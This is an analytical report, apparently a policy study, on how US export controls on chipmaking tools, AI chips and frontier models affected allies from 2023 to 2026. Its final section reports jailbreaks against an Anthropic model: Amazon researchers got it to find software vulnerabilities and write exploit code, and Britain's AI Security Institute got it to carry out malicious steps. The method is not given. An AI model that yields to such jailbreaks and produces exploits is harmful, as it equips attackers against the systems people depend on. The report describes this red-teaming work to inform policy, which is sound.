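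The change let officials who answer to the Dutch parliament decide individual licence applications. But the Netherlands got this control by adopting a restriction that Washington had already imposed, and the American licence requirement would return if the Dutch removed the machines from their list. The Dutch therefore had more freedom to decide a particular application than to abandon the policy.

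By then, Washington also wanted restrictions on servicing. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so cutting it off could eventually disable machines that Chinese factories already own. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* reported in April 2024 that the Americans were pressing the Dutch to stop this maintenance. ASML had a commercial reason to resist, because its sales contracts included maintenance and software updates.

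The Dutch government compromised by requiring ASML to get a licence to supply spare parts, software and technology for restricted machines, rather than banning servicing altogether. In September 2024, it extended this requirement to the two mid-range models and indicated that it planned no further servicing restrictions, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*.

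### An American bill to compel alignment

The second Trump administration kept pressing allies to tighten export controls. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* that Under Secretary Kessler threatened unilateral action in June 2025 if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not comply. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would write that threat into law.

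The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill would also ban sales of DUV immersion machines to any buyer in China, including factories that make older chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no later president could undo these controls alone. Allied governments could no longer get them lifted by persuading the White House.

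Supporters of the bill argue that the existing controls have a large gap. Chinese engineers have used DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times. This method costs more and produces fewer usable chips. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, says China will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says limiting sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster.

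Dutch ministers lobbied against the bill in Washington during the spring and summer. In November, the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). According to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026), the Dutch were working with the European Commission, Germany and France, and would ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it passed. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

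Opponents won some changes to the bill. After allies and American technology companies objected, its sponsors dropped a nationwide ban on one type of etching tool but kept the one on immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. Negotiators also replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for an American licence, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That change would help ASML only if Washington granted the licences.

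In early December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. A few days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for further restrictions on China.

### What the monopoly bought

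On one reading of this record, ASML's monopoly served the Netherlands fairly well. The Dutch adopted their main controls almost a year after the Americans, kept selling many DUV machines to China, took back licensing for two models and escaped the December 2024 rule. Washington negotiated for several years, although it could have imposed its own rules from the start.

Some of these gains had other causes. CSIS describes allied export control systems as much slower to change than the American one, so part of the delay may have been ordinary bureaucracy. The December exemption also covered many European countries that have no company like ASML. South Korea makes memory chips that American AI companies badly need, and Taiwan makes most of their processors, yet neither was exempt. The exemption looks more like a reward for having suitable controls than a concession to countries that control chokepoints.

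The other reading is that the Netherlands gave in on what mattered. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno report that a former Biden administration official told them the Dutch agreed to limit exports to China only "under significant duress". The official spoke of "hammers in the background", meaning extraterritorial controls that Washington was reluctant to use because of the diplomatic damage. This is one anonymous account, but it comes from the side that applied the pressure and had good reason to describe the deal as voluntary.

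The pressure may have gone beyond trade. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, says that the US government even brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. If so, the Dutch had to choose between an industrial interest and the alliance that protected them, much as Japan did in the fighter dispute. The institute adds that the Dutch could expect little help from the EU, where export controls are a national responsibility.

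The second reading fits the main decisions better, while the first explains much of their timing and administration. In the bargaining model, ASML's monopoly should have left Washington with a poor fallback if the Dutch refused to cooperate, because US policy on China depended on them. But the extraterritorial rules let Washington control ASML without Dutch consent, although using them would cause a quarrel with an ally. In 1982, European governments could defy such rules by ordering companies to ship finished turbines, but ASML needs American parts for each new machine. The Dutch therefore had some leverage because Washington wanted to avoid a quarrel, but probably not enough to let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

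ASML's monopoly also drew American pressure on the Netherlands. Washington would have had much less reason to threaten the Dutch if Chinese chipmakers could have bought equally good machines elsewhere.

### Who pays for the lost sales

ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, compared with nearly a third in 2025 and about half at one point in 2024. This decline overstates the harm from export controls, because Chinese customers were stocking up in 2024 and demand from AI companies has since increased ASML's sales elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, the company reported record sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion.

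The MATCH Act could cost ASML much more than the earlier rules. According to IO+, the usual estimate is $1 billion to $1.5 billion in lost servicing revenue, but up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. China has more than 300 DUV machines that need maintenance. Strong demand for AI chips would help ASML absorb the loss, but it would not compensate ASML for complying, since it would probably have made most of those other sales anyway.

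The cost would fall on ASML's employees as well as its shareholders, and more than half of those employees work in the Netherlands. The bill would also affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China might retaliate by restricting raw materials that other European industries need. According to IO+, under decrees that China issued in 2026, a foreign firm also risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by refusing to service a machine that American law forbids it to service.

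American toolmakers have lost Chinese business too, and the MATCH Act's sponsors say it would let them compete on equal terms with foreign rivals. But Washington has not always made American chip designers give up sales to China. It let Nvidia sell some advanced chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Dutch critics see this as evidence that American security concerns are negotiable when an American company stands to lose money.

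Park, a researcher at MIT, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its export controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last. Washington needs these countries because they make essential equipment and memory chips, but many of their companies depend on Chinese customers. Park also thinks uncertainty about American policy, such as the disagreement within the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales to China, makes cooperation harder to sustain.

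It is hard to say how much compensation an ally should get, because nobody knows what China would have bought without the controls or how soon it would have switched to its own suppliers. Direct payments to ASML would be difficult to justify while it is making record profits, though smaller suppliers might have a better case. Washington could instead offer something the Netherlands as a whole would value, such as secure access to American AI chips. If the 2023 understanding included such a promise, the three governments have not made it public.

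## On what terms allies get AI chips

Most US allies can buy AI chips without an individual US licence, but none has a right to keep doing so. Since January 2025, the United States has announced worldwide quotas and dropped them, struck separate deals with Gulf states, and brought more than twenty partners into Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains. In November 2026, it imposed new licence requirements on five friendly countries, including Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

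### The AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule on worldwide sales of AI chips. Until then, most allies had needed no licence to buy the chips. The rule divided countries into favoured, capped and embargoed groups.

Eighteen favoured countries had no cap on AI chips: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. About 150 others faced a cap, according to *The Final Countdown* (Zipp, 2025). Officials would normally refuse a licence for embargoed countries such as China.

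Seventeen of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32 were among the capped countries. They included Poland, Greece, the Baltic states and Portugal, a founding member of NATO. The four places with the most important chokepoints in chipmaking, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were on the favoured list. Ireland and New Zealand were also on it, though they have nothing comparable, so a chokepoint cannot have been a requirement.

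A company's home country mattered as well as its location. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, officials would presume in favour of a buyer whose headquarters or parent company was in a favoured country. A French company would therefore have found it easier than a Polish one to get chips for a data centre in Warsaw.

### What the cap allowed

BIS set the cap in units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

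989 × 16 = 15,824

Each capped country could import 790 million units from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the same figure in round numbers, 50,000 chips per country. BIS would normally approve applications up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A country that reached a security agreement with the United States could double its allowance. Companies that passed a separate US security review could buy outside the country cap.

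The cap was on total processing power, so a country could have imported fewer chips if it chose newer, more powerful ones. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 on the cap's measure of processing power, which would have limited a country to around 22,000 of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 34 times as much compute as a capped country could have imported over three years.

The limit might never have mattered for many of the capped allies. Latvia was unlikely to want 50,000 H100s by 2027, and a company in Lisbon could have rented compute in Madrid. The European complaint was therefore partly about status and partly about which EU countries could attract data centres in future. Malaysia, where foreign companies were building large data centres, would have reached its cap much sooner than Latvia or Portugal.

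### Why Washington dropped it

Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day BIS announced the rule. They said it was in America's interest for the EU to buy AI chips without limits, and that the EU was not a security risk. American companies also attacked the rule. Zipp reports that a major chipmaker called it "misguided".

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had been due to comply with most of it from 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, so the caps had no practical effect.

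Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and allies. In line with both sets of complaints, the Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The two influences are hard to separate because the allies and the chipmakers wanted the same thing. The timing points to commercial motives, since Trump visited the Gulf that same week and announced large investment deals with countries that the rule would have capped. Later policy also suggests that American companies had more influence than allies. When Washington restored some licence requirements in November 2026, it made an exception for American companies but none for members of Pax Silica. The European objections probably helped, but they might have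 achieved little if Nvidia had supported the caps.

The rule remained in BIS's regulations for another 18 months. That left exporters unsure which parts still applied, because BIS had used the rule to move some older restrictions elsewhere in the regulations. As late as June 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was explaining to clients that a 2023 requirement on sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies was still in force.

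Trump's officials also drafted a replacement for the Diffusion rule, but the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026. Despite the confusion, countries such as Poland and Portugal were better off than under the Diffusion rule, because their companies could keep buying chips without a quota.

### Deals with the Gulf states

Gulf countries negotiated their supply directly with Washington. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

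Qatar got a larger deal a year later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out the terms ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI). The department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar run by American companies.

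In return, the buyers must meet American requirements on physical security, remote access and checks on their customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department also linked the deal to an economic partnership that Trump and Qatar agreed in May 2025. It valued that partnership at at least $1.2 trillion, including direct investment in the United States.

The 100,000 chips for QAI happen to match the number of H100s that the Diffusion rule would have allowed a capped country with a security agreement. But QAI will probably buy newer, much more powerful chips, and the American companies will bring twice that number in addition. Qatar therefore did better by negotiating alone than it would have under the quota. It had advantages that few allies share, including cheap gas for electricity and ample money to invest.

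The figures are ceilings, and the department announced no penalty for itself if it approves fewer chips. Qatar could respond to a refusal by slowing its investments, which gives Washington some reason to keep its word. But data centres are hard to move, so Qatar's leverage may shrink after it has spent the money, unless it spreads its investment over the life of the deal.

Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and federal agencies can help to finance them. A buyer might get a cheaper loan this way, but the companies must still obey export controls, and buying through the programme does not exempt a country from later restrictions.

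### What Pax Silica members promise each other

Seven countries signed the first Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026): the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. Canada was not a member, although it is one of America's closest allies and supplies it with minerals.

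The *Pax Silica Declaration*, in the copy that Lithuania's government published, is less than two pages long. Its members say they want to reduce excessive dependencies, protect sensitive technologies, and work together on everything from minerals to frontier models. In the only sentence about access, they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or set a number of chips, a deadline or a complaints procedure.

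Washington has been willing to adjust the wording. The December 2025 version, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces, begins with a reference to President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. The Lithuanian copy leaves this out, which would have made the text easier for European governments to sign.

The European Commission signed the text for the EU on 25 June 2026. Washington was then restricting Europeans' access to frontier models, as Axios pointed out. Britain and Japan, both original members, had lost access to the same models. The text didn't require Washington to treat them differently, so Washington hadn't broken a promise.

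Among the members, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking inputs. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* also lists Gulf energy and capital, and Australian and Nordic minerals. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Washington will favour allies that control bottlenecks in the supply chain. Those allies may get more invitations and attention, but nothing in the declaration ties the number of chips a member can buy to what it contributes.

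On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other members signed a second statement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The other signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying that the declaration gives the group "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

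The signatories agreed to protect infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks, and sensitive technology, including software, know-how and manufacturing methods that would give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. They proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules. They also recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to new technologies, but again did not say how much access or who would decide.

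The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the AI supply chain security declaration the United States signed with nine other countries creates no common control list and no binding restrictions on exports to China. Citing the Financial Times, it says Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign later that week. Some EU governments worried that Washington's principles were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

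The money is modest so far. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had paid out. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. These projects could help stop smuggling, but they will not get any member more chips.

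### The rule of November 2026

BIS's announcement of a new chip rule is dated 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule, which took effect four days later, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, which also designates both Thailand and Brazil as "major non-NATO allies".

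Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). American policymakers were then examining Megaspeed, a company that had reportedly arranged $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

A buyer with headquarters or a parent company in the United States is generally exempt from this licence requirement, though the exporter must report the sale. The exemption makes some sense for security because American prosecutors can more easily pursue American companies, though American firms have broken export rules too. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

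The other main part of the rule applies worldwide. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from China or other embargoed countries. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

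The rule adds up the compute in linked data centres, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites. It also covers chips that an operator bought for another purpose and later rents to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also made claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to dispute.

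Suppose two companies each want 5,000 H100s for neighbouring data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The company with an American parent can import its chips without a licence, but the Malaysian-owned company needs one even if all its customers are local hospitals. The American-owned company would still not need a licence if it planned to rent 700 of its chips to Chinese firms, but it would if it planned to rent them 800.

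The same rule formally cancelled most of the Diffusion rule, including its worldwide caps. Companies in Warsaw and Lisbon can again buy chips without a licence, as long as they don't rent too many to Chinese customers. But the US kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips everywhere, so it can still legally restrict an ally's supply, even when the chips are made in Taiwan.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the Diffusion rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. This was partly right. The administration abandoned the quotas, but it still worried about chips reaching China through other countries and went back to licences to prevent it.

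### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Singapore's government said it was assessing the effects of the rule and talking to American officials. It also said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It did not threaten to leave Pax Silica or to withhold anything.

Malaysia had more money at stake. It attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). The rule threatens projects that were counting on Chinese customers, and lenders have begun to reassess the risk. Within days, the government said data centres must comply. It planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially told it the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia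 seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries. He also said Malaysia had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry.

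Malaysia has no obvious way to enforce that distinction. The rule restricts chip sales, so a Malaysian or Japanese investor still needs American permission to buy them. In 1982, France could order Dresser France to ship compressors that were already in its factory, but Malaysia can't order Nvidia to deliver chips that are still in Taiwan. Malaysia could make it harder for American companies with chip plants and data centres in the country to operate, but Anwar's remarks suggest that he does not want to.

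### Who gets to own the chips

American policy now often makes it easier for a partner to host AI chips than to own them. In Qatar, American companies can run twice as many of the agreed chips as the national company can buy. In the five countries under the November rule, American-owned data centres do not need the licence that locally owned ones do. The Diffusion rule had also favoured some owners, but it extended the advantage to companies from 18 partner countries.

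Even if BIS approves most applications, a Malaysian company can't tell its bank when its chips will arrive, while an American competitor can. Customers who want compute next spring may prefer the American company, and lenders may charge it less. If the Malaysian company sold a controlling stake to an American investor, it might qualify for the exemption and get its chips sooner, but it would no longer give Malaysia an independent supply of compute.

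Hosting still brings construction jobs, tax revenue and faster service for local users. But American ownership gives Washington another way to cut off access, as it did with Dresser France in the pipeline dispute. Washington can give instructions to the American operator of a data centre in Doha or Johor, as well as refuse the next shipment of chips. Chips that a local company owns and controls would probably keep working through a dispute, so they give the country a better fallback.

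European countries, Japan and South Korea don't face this choice at the moment. Their companies can own as many chips as they can pay for, and the main obstacles are money and electricity. But the five countries in the November rule were in the same position until that month.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who decides | What a partner can do about a refusal | What it gives in return |
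|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (never enforced) | BIS, within published quotas | Negotiate an agreement to double its quota | Security measures |
| Qatar deal | Commerce Department, up to agreed totals | Complain to Washington or slow its investments | Investment, American monitoring, most of the chips for US operators |
| AI exports programme | Commerce Department, choosing among companies' proposals | Look for another supplier | Purchases of American packages |
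| Pax Silica | Each government for itself | Raise it with other members | Help with supply chains and protecting technology |
| November 2026 rule | US government, one application at a time | Comment on the rule; the applicant can appeal | Checks on Chinese customers |

American officials make the final decision about chips in every case, but it is not always clear which officials. In November, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the chip rule and directed BIS to issue it. A partner that had spent months building a relationship with BIS might therefore not have been talking to the officials who wrote the rule.

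If BIS refuses a company's application, the company can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, whose decision is final. The company can't use the appeal to challenge the rule itself, and American law largely exempts export controls from ordinary court review. Anyone, including a foreign government, can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but BIS put the rule into effect before asking for comments.

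Partners know they have no formal say. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that they apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The United Arab Emirates already had a chip deal and belonged to Pax Silica when he said this. The working groups proposed in San Francisco could become a place for such consultation, but their planned subjects mostly concern protecting and using technology, not how Washington allocates it.

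Partners that give the most do not always get the most secure access. Qatar accepted American monitoring and promised large investments in return for capped imports, while Portugal made no particular concessions and has no cap. The difference depends mainly on how likely Washington thinks chips are to leak to China. A partner that wants better terms may therefore gain more from strict customs checks and a record of catching smugglers than from another investment pledge, although Singapore's reputation for strong law enforcement did not keep it off the list.

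## The suspension and return of frontier model access in 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two of the most capable AI models, both developed by Anthropic. Allies' complaints seem to have done little to end it. The US lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised the government more access and help. Britain had more success in October, when it regained early access to new American models for its safety testers.

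### Project Glasswing and the June executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and agencies so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. By mid-June, it had granted access to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

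Allies therefore depended on a company's choice of partners before Washington intervened. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model at first, while EU institutions openly demanded access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of talks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was to receive it.

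On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not mention allies. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

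### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

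At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

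The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood from officials that the jailbreak was the reason, and it obeyed the order but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

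### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can do this confidentially and without changing its general rules. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require licences when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

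The power over military intelligence is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians and Danes. The power over emerging technology is broader, but the department still had to show that giving someone access to a model is an export. If an analyst in Bonn asks Fable 5 to check some code, the analyst receives only the model's written answer. The trained parameters stay on Anthropic's servers, and the analyst couldn't run the model without Anthropic.

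The Commerce Department had long treated this kind of remote use as a service. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. Under the existing rules, a company in the United States can give a foreign national the machine-readable version of a program without "exporting" the source code, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make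 that an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The US government lifted it a week later, so the court may never rule on whether it was lawful. The order's legal basis was weak, but this did little to help allied governments because Anthropic, the company best placed to challenge the order, chose to negotiate.

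### Why Americans lost access too

The order let American citizens and permanent residents keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI developers at up to 70%. Many of them are presumably citizens or permanent residents, but the order could still have stopped many engineers from working on their own product.

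Anthropic therefore withdrew both models for everyone. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

This probably helped the allies, because American companies and agencies also wanted the models back. The allies may not have that support next time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship. If developers learn to check nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access, and fewer people in the United States would have a reason to object.

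### What allies lost

Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports that the order covered even citizens of the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which share intelligence with the United States more closely than other allies do. The order also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

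The immediate damage was limited, however. The order named only two models, and Anthropic's others stayed available, so organisations that already had Mythos Preview could presumably continue to use it. The two named models had been out for three days, so few ministries or banks could have come to rely on Fable 5. An order against a model they had used every day for a year would do far more harm.

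Allied governments also lost a source of information. To prepare their own defences, they needed to know what the new models could do, and testing the models directly was the best way to find out.

### What allied governments did

Britain began lobbying the White House for an exemption within days, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Politicians in Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a warning, and more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it.

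The G7 leaders met at Evian in France in the week after the order. They had a working lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who asked for a US-led international coalition to set rules on safety and access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that they did not discuss the suspension and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

At the summit, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. Allies could regain access this way, but Washington would decide who qualified. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, warns that allies would compete for places on a list that the United States could change at will. A government hoping for a place has reason not to criticise the system in public, and perhaps not to make joint demands with governments less likely to get one.

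The EU had a partial substitute in GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work. This was useful because the June order applied to only one developer. But OpenAI is also American, so switching to it could not protect the EU against a general restriction on American models.

Two other diplomatic efforts came too late to affect the suspension. On 1 July, Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a new technology dialogue and how often, and at what level, officials would meet. The dialogue was expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, had said that NATO had to adapt to AI. But access to models was barely on the official agenda, and Stanciuc expected it to come up mainly in private conversations.

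The European Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity in July. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the plan aims to improve Europe's own ability to evaluate models and to create a more orderly way of getting secure access to them.

### Why Washington lifted the order

Washington restored access in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
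| 9 June | Public release | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Public access worldwide | US organisations, with talks on adding foreign partners |

The letter of 26 June exempted a list of American organisations and their foreign employees. A German engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, while the German government could not. Washington was evidently willing to trust foreign nationals if an approved American organisation was responsible for them.

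The letter said that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When Washington lifted the remaining controls, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government research.

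None of these reasons concerned the allies. The G7 leaders had not discussed the order, and every organisation on the first approved list was American. Allied anger may have made officials keener to find a solution, and it could help explain why they were soon discussing access for foreign partners. But Anthropic already wanted those partners in Glasswing. The evidence suggests that allied pressure played at most a small part in getting the order lifted, and that Anthropic made the concessions that mattered.

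### Whether the order was justified

The first argument for the order is that, in controlled tests, Mythos 5 reportedly got into almost all of the NSA's computer systems within hours. Fable 5 was the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using similar abilities.

British testers had also found weaknesses in those safeguards. Xander Davies of AISI said on 9 June that his team had built a jailbreak within a few hours, and that after two more days it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. He described this as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Officials who then heard from Amazon could reasonably fear that somebody would soon find one, and a suspension, unlike an attack on a power grid, could be reversed if they were wrong.

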